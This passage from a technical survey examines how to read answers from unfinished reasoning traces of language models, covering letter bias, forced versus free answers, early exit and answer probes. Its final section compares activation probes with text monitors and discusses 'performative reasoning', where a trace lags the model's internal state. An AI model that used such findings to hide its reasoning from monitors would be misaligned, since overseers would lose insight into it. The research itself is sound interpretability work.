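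With four options, the experimenter can take four readings, rotating the list so that each option appears once beside each letter. PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues, saves computation by estimating the letter preferences on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and dividing them out of a single reading of each remaining question. In the example, the preferences are 6/7 for A and 1/7 for B, and dividing them out of the first reading gives 0.60 again.

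Reordering the options is harder in the middle of a trace, because the reasoning may already refer to them by letter. If the trace contains "B can't be right" and the experimenter reorders only the options, that sentence rejects the wrong answer. The experimenter can change the letters in the trace too, but the model then has to process the whole trace again. Alternatively, the experimenter can restate the options in a new order after the cut, but this adds more inserted text. Neither method removes any influence the original order had on the reasoning. For example, the model may have examined option A first and never seriously considered the others.

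### Letter and order effects in recent models

The bias persists in newer models when they answer immediately. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, including Qwen3 models and small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The paper repeated each question with every rotation of its options and rescaled the next-token probabilities of the answer letters to sum to 1. In one example, Phi-3-mini was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, and it chose A whether A was heat, electrical, solar or light. When heat was listed under another letter, it still got 32% to 44% of the probability.

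They show that a common measure of letter bias, the standard deviation of how often a model picks each letter, is the product of two quantities:

letter bias = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The skew is how unevenly its answers to those questions are spread across the letters. Questions with a stable answer don't add to the skew, because rotating the options puts the chosen one at each letter exactly once.

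The usual corrections change different quantities. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the correct answer had the best letter than when it had the worst. PriDe reduced this gap to 9.6 points and also lowered the skew, but barely changed the flip rate. So a correction based on an average letter preference can't be relied on to fix the readout for an individual question.

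Multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order reduced the gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

Reasoning usually makes option order matter less on questions with a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers to MMLU questions to each letter in turn and graded the models' written answers. For eight models answering directly, the gap in score between the best and worst letters averaged 8.0 points. When the prompt told them to think step by step, the gap averaged 3.5. DeepSeek-V4's gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.5, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. In its longer thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.2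 scored nearly the same at every letter.

There were large exceptions. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. Solved examples in the prompt can still add bias, as they did for GPT-3. Five solved examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 points to 10.1 when it answered directly. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that a medical language model given solved examples chose A for 76% of questions, although A was correct for only 32.2%.

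Reasoning may not reduce position bias when a question has no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates position bias along with risk aversion from four models' choices. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B, it reversed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. The models' choices also became more deterministic overall, which may explain some of the increases but not the reversal.

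### Does the bias come from reading logits?

The bias might come from reading next-token logits instead of letting the model write an answer. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared the two methods on questionnaires and decision tasks about personality and risk. These often include items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A respondent who agrees with both probably tends to agree with statements in general.

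The researchers separate this tendency from the trait just as swapping two options separates a letter bias from a preference. Half the difference between a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item reflects the trait, and half their sum reflects the tendency. On a personality questionnaire, the tendency accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation among 56 models, compared with 9% to 16% among people.

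A questionnaire whose items all point the same way makes a biased respondent look consistent, because the bias pushes every answer in the direction of the trait. If bias drives the answers, this apparent consistency should fall as the share of reversed items rises. It did in all ten conditions tested, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. The conditions varied in the order of the options, whether earlier items stayed in the prompt, and whether the models wrote one of the allowed answers or the researchers read the logits. Since the pattern also appeared when the models wrote their answers, reading logits doesn't create the bias.

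This is weaker evidence that the two methods give the same answer to a particular question, because each correlation summarizes 22 to 30 questionnaires and tasks. Some agreement is also automatic, because the models wrote their answers with greedy decoding restricted to the allowed answers. If each allowed answer is a single token, this selects the one with the highest logit. The comparison doesn't test whether the probabilities match how often a model would give each answer under sampling.

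### Different wordings of the answer prefix

Unlike these experiments, *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer prefix at a cut point in a trace, as a check on a search method. The method develops several partial traces at once and regularly forces an answer from each. It keeps traces whose forced answers look confident and differ from one another. To compare two answers, it averages the model's hidden states (its internal activations) over each answer's tokens and computes the cosine similarity between the averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

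The researchers tried three prefixes with Qwen3-8B on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. One prefix was "Final answer:", another referred to the reasoning so far, and the third introduced the model's best answer for now. Across 100 partial traces, the hidden states from different prefixes had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. The full search scored almost the same with each prefix. Its accuracy ranged from 94.4% to 94.6%, and it found 69.1% to 69.5% of the possible kinds of solution.

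This is good evidence that the search method tolerates rewording on this puzzle, but it is little evidence about answer probabilities, which the test didn't compare across prefixes. The hidden states come from the tokens of an answer the model has already written. If two prefixes lead to the same answer, those states may be similar even if the answer's probability was 0.9 after one prefix and 0.4 after the other.

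A similarity of 0.95 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the states are for different answers. It corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. The log-odds between two possible next tokens depend on one direction in the model's final hidden state, so a modest difference in that direction can reverse their ranking. In the same paper, text embeddings of full responses to one problem also had an average similarity of 0.95, and Fang and colleagues blame such high similarity for the embeddings' failure to separate different solutions. Those embeddings came from another model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that responses can differ in important ways even when their average similarity is 0.95.

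The search scores have a similar limitation. The method measures confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which averaged 0.95 on Game of 24 and never fell below 0.87. A ten-token answer with a mean of 0.95 has a probability of only 0.60 as a whole. The search also compares partial traces that all have the same prefix, so a wording that raised every confidence score equally would not change the selection.

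The result is therefore compatible with Mo and colleagues' finding that two prefixes often produced different answers early in a trace. Wang and Zhu also compared five inserted phrases in their work on forced and free answers.

### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Many uses of a readout depend on how it changes along a trace. As with unscored spellings of an answer, a constant letter bias shifts the log-odds equally at every cut point, so it cancels when the experimenter compares two of them, but a bias that varies with the reasoning doesn't cancel. The next table continues the Canberra example, with Canberra always listed as A. In each row, the reasoning moves the model's unbiased probability of Canberra from 0.20 to 0.60.

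| Bias towards A | Early reading | Late reading | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.79 |
| 6 to 1 at both cut points | 0.60 | 0.90 | +1.79 |
| 6 to 1 early, none late | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

With a constant bias, the change in log-odds is correct, but the probability rises by 0.30 instead of 0.40. Canberra also appears to lead from the start, so an estimate of when the model settled on its answer would be wrong. If the bias fades, the readings stay flat and show none of the reasoning's progress.

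Written answers alone can't show which kind of bias a model has. A constant bias changes the top answer only when the options are close, and Ok and colleagues found that flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities. So the same bias will change fewer answers as reasoning makes a model more certain. This could explain why the gaps in Li and colleagues' experiment usually shrank with reasoning, and why Mo and colleagues' two prefixes disagreed less often late in the trace, even if the biases stayed the same.

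The change of direction in Qwen3 8B's economic choices is better evidence that a bias can interact with the reasoning. GPT-3's tendency to repeat recent answers suggests one way this could happen. If a reasoning model has the same tendency, mentioning Sydney in the trace, even to reject it, might raise Sydney's probability for a while, and a correction measured with an empty trace would not account for that increase.

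To check whether the letter bias stays constant, the experimenter can take readings in both option orders at every cut point and compute the bias each time, as in the worked example. If the bias is roughly constant, the changes in log-odds from a single order are usable; otherwise, each point on the curve needs its own correction. The same approach works for comparing two answer prefixes. A steady difference between their log-odds means that the choice of prefix shifts the curve without changing its shape, although it doesn't show which prefix is closer to the model's answer in actual use.

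## Forced answers compared with what the model says when it continues

In *"My Answer is C"* (2024), written when few models produced long traces, Xinpeng Wang, Bolei Ma and colleagues compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model named in its written reply to a multiple-choice question. For some models, the two disagreed on more than 60% of questions, because a reply could open with "Sure" or turn into a refusal. Much of the disagreement remained even when the prompt pushed the model to begin with a letter.

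In those experiments, only a sentence or two separated the first token from the written answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the cut point and its final answer, so a difference between its forced and free answers may only mean that it hadn't finished reasoning when it was cut off.

### One forced answer against eight continuations

Wang and Zhu measured this difference directly. They tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and two sizes of Qwen3, each with thinking mode on and off. With thinking off, Qwen3 still reasons in its reply, but it writes about 700 tokens per MATH-500 problem instead of 2,900.

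For each problem, they generated a trace and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each cut, they inserted "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of a LaTeX box, and the model filled the box by greedy decoding. They also sampled eight continuations from each cut without inserting anything and counted how many ended with the right answer.

The table shows the results on MATH-500. The "free" and "forced" columns come from the paper's comparison of benchmarks, and the last four columns come from its list of gaps at successive cut points. That list does not include Qwen3-8B without thinking.

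| Model | Free, 10% | Forced, 10% | Difference | Listed gap, 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 75 | 34 | 41 | 54 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 70 | 25 | 45 | 51 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 76 | 29 | 47 | 41 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 74 | 21 | 53 | – | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92 | 22 | 70 | 70 | 38 | 12 | 6 |

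The "difference" and "listed gap" columns should match at the 10% mark, but they do so only for gpt-oss-120b. For Qwen3-32B with thinking, the paper contains two more versions of the result for free continuation. It is 82% in a diagram, while in the text at least six of the eight continuations were right on 70% of problems. The gap for this model at the 10% mark is 36, 41, 48 or 54 points, depending on the version used.

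The abstract states that forced answers failed on 42% of the problems that continuations could solve, but the 208 such failures counted in the paper are 42% of all 500 problems and about 59% of the 350 that met the six-of-eight standard. These inconsistencies change the size of the gap but don't eliminate it. At the 10% mark, forced answers were right 21% to 34% of the time, and continuations were right 70% to 92% of the time.

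By the middle of the trace, the gap had shrunk to between 6 and 12 points. A finer test with Qwen3-32B shows that nearly all of the change came from forced answers becoming more accurate. Between the 2% and 50% marks, their accuracy rose from 32% to 91%, while that of continuations stayed close to 90%. Wang and Zhu ran this test on 50 problems, but the percentages fit a total of only 34, so a single problem changes the forced-answer accuracy by about three points.

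### Does the model know the answer early?

The martingale property implies that, for any model, free continuations averaged over many traces should be as accurate as the finished traces at every cut point, including before the first token. A model that solves 82% of problems should score about 82% from the 10% mark even if the first tenth of its traces contains nothing useful. The high, flat line for continuations therefore doesn't support Wang and Zhu's reading that the model knows the answer almost from the beginning.

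The same property can be used to check the data. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on MATH-500, the accuracy of continuations fell from 81% at the halfway point to 67.5% at the 90% mark. A limit on continuation length is a more likely cause than the one Wang and Zhu suggest, which is that later tokens disturb an answer the model already had. In an appendix, they mention capping each continuation at twice the length of the remaining trace, which would cut off the most answers when little of the trace is left. Disturbance by later tokens would also have lowered the accuracy of the finished traces, but 82% of them were right.

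Comparing a continued trace with a fresh start directly shows what the early part of the trace contributes. On MATH-500, the first tenth of the trace raised Qwen3-32B's score by only 1.4 points over working from the question alone. Wang and Zhu argue that on GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, the partial trace is essential, because a vote among eight traces started from scratch scored far below their method. The gap is 14 to 20 points in the main text but 20 to 37 in an appendix.

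That vote is a questionable baseline. A vote over eight Qwen3-32B traces scored 53%, while a single trace scored 81%. Voting seldom lowers a model's score, let alone by 28 points. Another appendix restricts the comparison to problems the model could solve. There, the same kind of vote scored 71.5%, compared with 73.4% for continuations from the 10% mark. Across the four models in that comparison, the first tenth of the trace added 0.2 to 3.4 points over the vote, and the first half added 4.7 to 8.8.

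So the trace did matter on GPQA, but mostly in its later parts, and for Qwen3-32B the pattern was almost the same as on MATH-500. Some of the later increase may also come from the choice of problems. A problem counted as solvable if at least one of four traces got it right, which favors traces that happened to be heading for the right answer. A continuation that starts from a longer piece of the trace benefits more from this selection.

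Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens in partial traces with random ones, using 50 problems. At the 10% mark, this lowered accuracy only from 97.5% to 94.8%, and they conclude that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. It is at least as plausible that the model didn't need the damaged text because it could solve these problems again from the question. At the halfway mark, where the trace contained more useful work, the same damage lowered accuracy by 9.3 points.

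Continuations from the 10% mark were also long, averaging 2,276 tokens on a sample of MATH-500 problems, compared with 2,163 tokens left in the original traces. The model could therefore have worked through nearly the whole problem while continuing. The lengths don't prove that the work was unfinished at the 10% mark, because models often go on writing after they have settled on an answer.

These lengths also matter for BAEE, the paper's proposed early-exit rule, which replaces the forced answer with a vote among the eight continuations. Its most accurate version raised Qwen3-32B's score on MATH-500 from 82% to 86%. The vote is a likelier source of this gain than early stopping, because each continuation had as much room to overthink as the trace it replaced. Wang and Zhu, however, credit most of the gain to stopping the model before it can overthink and abandon a right answer. BAEE can save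 waiting time if the continuations run in parallel, but it uses an estimated 3.6 to 5 times the tokens of one full trace.

### Two kinds of failure

The failures don't all have the same explanation. In the problem with nested powers of two, discussed earlier, the forced answer was an intermediate value from the calculation. Wang and Zhu put 30% of the 208 failures in this class and describe them as calculations that the model had begun but not completed. That description contradicts the claim that the model already knew the answer in these cases. Another 59% were outputs of one or two characters, which could have almost any explanation, since many correct answers on MATH-500 are just as short.

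The remaining 11% were sign or counting errors, and here their explanation is stronger. One problem asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations from the 10% mark reached −50, but the forced answer there was 50, and it was still 50 at the 80% mark. By then the model had very probably written −50 somewhere, so unfinished work is a poor explanation, and the inserted text seems to have caused the error.

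The prompt boundary problem may be the mechanism, if the vocabulary has a token that joins an opening brace to a minus sign. Wang and Zhu don't test this, but moving the brace out of the prefix and letting the model write it would be an easy test.

### Five ways of asking

Wang and Zhu tried five inserted texts at the 10% mark on 100 MATH-500 problems to see whether the gap depended on the wording of the inserted text. Three of the texts led into a LaTeX box and two did not. The table cells give the percentage of correct answers.

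| Inserted text | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, with box | 35 | 27 | 26 |
| "Natural" wording, with box | 41 | 28 | 23 |
| "Soft" wording, with box | 35 | 29 | 18 |
| "Final answer:", no box | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Request for a bare number, no box | 5 | 22 | 0 |
| Nothing inserted (free continuation) | 80 | 78 | 94 |

The gap persists under all five wordings, which they say rules out format sensitivity, but its size varied greatly with the wording. For Qwen3-32B, the same problems cut at the same point gave between 5% and 41% right answers, depending only on the wording. gpt-oss-120b got none of a hundred problems right with one wording but 26% with a box, so the zero looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a measurement of what the model had worked out.

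The paper also compares the two groups of wordings across different sets of models. Its range for the boxed wordings, 39 to 45 points, covers only Qwen3-32B, while its range for the others, 56 to 94 points, covers all three models. Across all three, the boxed wordings left gaps of 39 to 76 points, so the ranges overlap. Within each model, however, every boxed wording left a smaller gap than every unboxed one.

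Wang and Zhu treat the dependence on wording as support for their theory, which predicts that a more unusual insertion will disrupt the model's output more. They used their own judgment to rank the five texts by how unusual each would be for the model, and the ranking exactly matched the order of the average gaps. They could not measure how far each text shifted the model's output, because the interfaces they used returned only the most probable tokens.

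### When the closing marker doesn't end the reasoning

Most readouts insert the marker that closes the reasoning, on the assumption that the model then stops reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, examined what models write when given only this marker in the middle of a trace. The cut points came from two early-exit methods, DEER and DynaSoR. DynaSoR prompts the model for a trial answer every 256 tokens and exits once three in a row agree.

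A model that has really moved on to its answer has no need to write the closing marker again, so Koh and colleagues counted how often a second marker appeared. The rates below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | After DEER's exit | After DynaSoR's exit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
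| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The problem is therefore common in two of the models and rare in the other two. Model size doesn't explain the split, since the two 14-billion-parameter models differ so much. On one set of competition problems, QwQ-32B wrote a second marker 57.5% of the time. No model wrote a second marker when it had produced the first one itself.

The rate also depended on how much reasoning the cut removed. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DEER on MATH-500, it was low when the cut removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths. The rate was also higher when the trial answer was wrong. For QwQ-32B, a second marker followed 76.6% of the time when the trial answer was wrong, while the published totals imply a rate of about 35% when it was right.

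The text before the second marker looks like the missing part of the trace. It contains nearly all the occurrences of "Wait", it usually ends with a boxed answer, and its length rises with the number of reasoning tokens the early exit saved (a correlation of 0.67). On MATH-500 with DEER, QwQ-32B's replies had a median length of 2,451 tokens when a second marker appeared and 278 when it didn't.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted marker had too little influence on what came next. They tested this by adding a constant to the marker's scores in attention, the part of the model that sets how much each earlier token affects the next one. This cut the DeepSeek model's rate with DEER from 16.3% to 3.8%, while the same change to other tokens brought no clear reduction or made things worse. Simply forbidding the second marker lengthened replies from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens on average and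 lowered accuracy by about four points, so the repeated marker results from continued reasoning rather than causing it.

The continued reasoning was often useful. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the DeepSeek model had resumed its reasoning, strengthening the marker lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Forced answers were again less accurate than free ones, here at cut points where most trial answers had met DEER's confidence threshold.

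A readout with an answer prefix is less exposed to this problem than one that inserts the marker alone, because the model has no chance to resume reasoning before it answers. The DeepSeek model's rate fell to 1.6% when Koh and colleagues placed a box directly after the marker, and to 0.1% when they instead put a sentence announcing the final answer before the marker. A measure that reads the token right after the marker, such as the entropy in *EAT*, lacks this protection because that token may begin more reasoning.

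The box experiment is also evidence against Wang and Zhu's warning that every early-exit method based on forced answers has the same gap. With a box straight after the marker at DEER's exit points, the DeepSeek model averaged 74.2% over the five benchmarks, compared with 73.3% when it could write freely after the marker and 76.9% with its full reasoning. The forced-exit rule that Wang and Zhu tested lost 41 to 62 points, but it accepted the first answer it got, however improbable. DEER exits only when confidence is above a threshold, here 0.95, which screens out many cut points where forcing an answer would be premature.

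### A more careful readout

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) studied whether instructions and settings that shorten a model's reasoning give it a better answer at a given moment or only make it stop sooner. They needed a reliable way to read a model's answer from an unfinished trace, so they built and checked one with unusual care. They tested three Qwen3 models and two sizes of gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

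The researchers' procedure avoids several errors described in earlier sections. They stored the trace as the token IDs the model had produced, cut that list after a fixed number of tokens and appended the tokens that close the reasoning. Converting the trace to text and back could have changed the tokens near the cut. They instructed the model in the system prompt to reply with a single letter. They then ran the model once to get probabilities over the full vocabulary and added up the probabilities of every one-token spelling of each letter, with and without a leading space. They recorded the option mass before rescaling.

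The way to close the reasoning depended on the model. For Qwen3, the researchers used a first-person sentence from Qwen's documentation stating that time is short and the model must answer now, followed by the closing marker. Paraphrasing the sentence or using the marker alone gave the same overall pattern. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning and their answers in separate channels, so the researchers closed the reasoning channel and opened the answer channel. The option mass averaged at least 98% for gpt-oss and at least 96% for Qwen3-14B after 512 tokens, but it was about 94% for Qwen3-14B on the MMLU-Pro questions still unfinished after 2,048 tokens.

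To validate the readout, Carlon and colleagues applied it to completed reasoning and compared the top letter with the answer the model had written. Agreement ranged from 98.3% to 100% across twelve combinations of model, benchmark and setting, with 36 disagreements in 10,627 comparisons. Mismatches were much rarer than in the 2024 results. But the test covers only the end of the trace, where the model was about to answer anyway and where Wang and Zhu also found hardly any gap.

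For unfinished traces, they checked the readout against short written answers. The model received the same closing text and wrote up to 16 tokens by greedy decoding, without being limited to the listed letters. In the largest test, with Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, the written answers were right 59.1% of the time after 512 tokens of reasoning, and the answers read from letter probabilities were right 59.7% of the time. After 2,048 tokens, the figures were 70.9% and 72.1%. For traces that had already finished, both scores use the model's natural answer, which narrows the gap between them. Greedy decoding also makes some agreement automatic, as in the comparison by Meyer and colleagues. Still, the test shows that reading probabilities instead of a written answer adds little error when the reply format is right. It can't show whether the model would have answered differently after more reasoning.

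### Controls with the wrong reasoning

A forced answer may be right because of the trace or because the model could guess it from the question alone. To separate these explanations, Carlon and colleagues replaced each partial trace with other text of the same length: the reasoning for a different question, the original tokens shuffled, or random tokens. The table gives accuracy pooled over both benchmarks and several cut points.

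| Text before the forced answer | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 39% | 52% |
| Original tokens, shuffled | 33% | 43% |
| Random tokens | 31% | 39% |
| Reasoning about another question | 21% | 34% |

The original reasoning did best, so the readout picks up information specific to the trace, though how much is less clear. The paper emphasizes the drop of about 18 points when the reasoning came from another question, but that text did worse than random tokens, so it must have misled the models. The original reasoning did better than random tokens by 8 points for gpt-oss-20b and 13 for Qwen3-14B. Shuffled reasoning kept some of this advantage, perhaps because the words in a trace can indicate the answer even out of order.

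To check that the readout could detect an early answer, the researchers wrote 96 questions that contained no information about the answer, and artificial traces that stated a candidate answer either within the first 64 tokens or somewhat later. After 64 tokens, the readout was right 100% of the time for the early version and 25% for the late one, the rate for guessing among four options. After 512 tokens, both reached 100%. This confirms that the cutting and scoring work, but copying a stated answer is the easiest case. The test doesn't show how well the readout detects an answer that the model has worked out but not yet written down.

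### How much of the gap comes from the forcing

The two studies overlap enough for a rough comparison. On GPQA-Diamond, the forced answers that Wang and Zhu took from gpt-oss-120b at the 10% mark were right 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options. The same model scored 38.9% in Carlon and colleagues' readout before it had done any reasoning. For Qwen3-8B with thinking, Wang and Zhu found 26% accuracy after a tenth of the trace, or about 690 tokens, while Carlon and colleagues found 36.9% after 512 tokens.

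The answer format is the most likely reason. In the procedure Wang and Zhu describe, the inserted text contains no closing marker, so the model has to give its final answer in the middle of its reasoning. They also count any output other than the right letter as wrong, whereas Carlon and colleagues' method always picks one of the listed letters, so some guesses count as correct.

Carlon and colleagues didn't sample free continuations for this comparison, but by the martingale argument those would have been about as accurate as the finished traces, which scored 69.7% for gpt-oss-120b and 57.9% for Qwen3-8B. The gaps between forced answers and continuations would then be about 31 and 21 points, compared with 63 and 38 in the study by Wang and Zhu. This is only a rough comparison because the cut points and sampling settings differ. Roughly half of the early gap on these questions seems to have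 come from how the answer was forced, while the rest remained under a careful readout. Unfinished reasoning is the simplest explanation for the rest, although a behavioral test can't rule out an answer stored in a form that only a probe could read.

### An available answer and a decision

Carlon and colleagues write that their readouts measure "which answer is available, not when the model decided". Some letter always has the highest probability, so a readout returns an answer at every cut point, including those where the model has not yet considered the options. In the random-token control, Qwen3-14B had a right answer available 39% of the time, even though it could not have decided anything in the preceding text.

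Separating finished traces from unfinished ones changed what the researchers concluded about shorter reasoning. After 512 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b was 19 points more accurate with its reasoning effort set to low than with it set to high. Pairs of traces in which only the low-effort one had finished accounted for 15.8 of those points. Pairs in which neither had finished accounted for the other 3.2, and the difference within that group was not statistically significant. The 19-point gap is therefore little evidence that low effort leads to better early reasoning.

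Instructing Qwen3-14B to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro after 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. The share of traces that had already finished correctly rose from 18.2% to 31.9%, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which both traces were unfinished. So in this case the instruction changed both the answer available mid-reasoning and when the model stopped.

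Anyone who averages readouts over many traces has to make the same separation, because the easy questions drop out first. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA-Diamond were still running, and their forced answers were right 29.7% of the time. Accuracy over all questions, with finished traces keeping their answers, was 59.1%. A curve based on unfinished traces alone can therefore fall even if no individual trace gets worse. Wang and Zhu avoid this by cutting at percentages of each trace's length, but that length is known only after the model finishes, so a system deciding whether to stop a running model can't use such cut points.

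Carlon and colleagues also tested how much the early part of a reasoning trace determines the final answer. They took questions that Qwen3-14B had answered wrongly, kept the first 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens of the trace, and either forced an answer at once or let the model reason further first. Immediate answers were right 20.0% to 30.1% of the time, depending on the benchmark and cut point, and answers after a long continuation were right 26.5% to 38.2% of the time. This improvement is far smaller than the gaps that Wang and Zhu report, which is expected because the model tends to get these questions wrong however long it reasons. Between 35.8% and 55.8% of the continuations returned to the original wrong answer, so the early tokens often led to the same mistake but did not always determine the answer.

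## Forced answers compared with internal probes and readers of the text

Forcing an answer changes the text the model is working from, which can cause errors. Two other methods do not alter the reasoning trace. A probe predicts the final answer from the model's activations, and a text monitor, a second language model, predicts it from the words written so far. A forced-answer readout may agree with one of these because both detect the same belief, but they can also agree for less interesting reasons.

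### How a probe and a text monitor work

For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers called an activation. The simplest probe multiplies one token's activation by learned weights to get a score for each answer. This probe hardly works in the middle of a trace. When Boppana and colleagues tried it with DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, its accuracy averaged over all positions was 31.9% at best, barely above chance. An attention probe, which can use every token up to the cut point, reached 88.0%.

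An attention probe takes a weighted average of the activations. In the version that Sarfati and colleagues write out, the weights come from a softmax:

*α*ₜ = exp(*g* · *h*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*g* · *h*ⱼ)

*v* = Σₜ *α*ₜ *h*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ is the activation of token *t*, and *g* is a learned vector that determines which tokens count most. Another set of learned weights turns the average *v* into a score for each answer letter, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model works out at token 300 that B is right and then checks A for the next 500 tokens, the probe can still give most of the weight to the tokens near token 300.

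Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer. They let the model finish its traces, then labeled each trace with the letter the model finally gave, right or wrong. They cut the traces at random points and adjusted only the probe's weights, so that it gave that letter a higher probability based on the activations before the cut. They tested the probes on 528 held-out MMLU-Redux questions.

What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. If the label is the final answer of the finished trace, each label is one sample of where the model might end up if it continued from the cut. A well-trained probe therefore estimates the distribution of answers the model would reach by continuing to reason, as far as this can be read from the activations, rather than the answer it would give if forced to stop at the cut.

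Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the text monitor. They gave it the question, the options and the partial trace, and asked which letter the model that wrote the trace would most likely choose. They told it not to solve the question, to treat a mere review of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

### Easy and hard questions in two large models

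Boppana and colleagues compared all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. For R1, the forced prompt was the marker that closes the reasoning, followed by an opening brace and, on the next line, `"answer": "`. The model then produced a single token at temperature 0. The researchers scored each method by how often it predicted the model's own final answer.

The probe and the forced answers both did well from the first step on MMLU-Redux but started near chance on GPQA-Diamond. The monitor caught up only later on MMLU-Redux but improved at about the same rate as the other two on GPQA-Diamond. On one history question, the probe gave B a probability above 90% from the start, while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, by which they mean a mismatch between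 the text and the apparent internal state, not deception. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe and the text changed their answer together at step 38, when the reasoning took into account that the question was about Python 3.

To measure the mismatch, they fitted a curve to each method's accuracy along the trace and averaged the difference between the slopes.

| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answer vs. monitor |
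|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the monitor's accuracy rose as fast as the other method's. For R1, the values differ sharply between easy and hard questions with either readout. For gpt-oss-120b, they differ much less, and the values on hard questions are still more than half of those on easy ones.

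A curve's average slope depends only on where it starts and ends. If all the methods end at about the same accuracy, the measure roughly equals the monitor's disadvantage at the start. Part of that disadvantage comes from the monitor's instructions, which require it to reply "N/A" until the text contains a hint. It therefore can't predict much from the first few sentences, whereas the probe and the forced answer can draw on anything the model recalls from the question. So the table is good evidence that R1 could answer many MMLU-Redux questions before it reasoned, but weaker evidence that the trace hides a belief, because a monitor allowed to solve the questions might have predicted many of the same answers.

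The probe and the forced answer also disagreed sometimes, and neither was always the better predictor. When they disagreed early in R1's traces, the forced answer was right more often. For gpt-oss-120b, the probe was better on MMLU-Redux and the forced answer on GPQA-Diamond, perhaps because the probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux.

### Where forced answers fall behind

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The probes' average accuracy rose with model size from 55% to 73%, compared with 88% for R1. They take this as a sign that larger models know more answers from the start.

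For the two smallest models, forced answers were less accurate than the probes throughout the trace. For the two larger models, the methods were about equally accurate in the first half, but then the forced answers became less accurate while the probes improved.

The researchers suspect that the forced prompt is off-policy, meaning that the model would hardly ever produce such text by itself. A small model interrupted mid-reasoning and given a partial JSON record may not respond with the answer it has been working towards. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they also suggest that the forced answer depends too heavily on whatever the model is computing at that moment. This would fit the cases in which Wang and Zhu got an intermediate value from a calculation instead of its result.

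Unfinished reasoning can't easily explain a decline in the second half, when the model has more reasoning to draw on. The prompt is a likelier cause, which could be tested by using a second answer prefix on the same traces. Some of the gap may not be error, however. A model examining option C might really answer C if stopped there, while a probe trained on final answers learns to ignore options the model later rejects.

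### Answers that are available before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues forced their 32-billion-parameter forecasting model to answer before it had reasoned, and compared these answers with the ones it gave after normal reasoning. They sampled ten of each per question. The forced answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets from another news source. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning.

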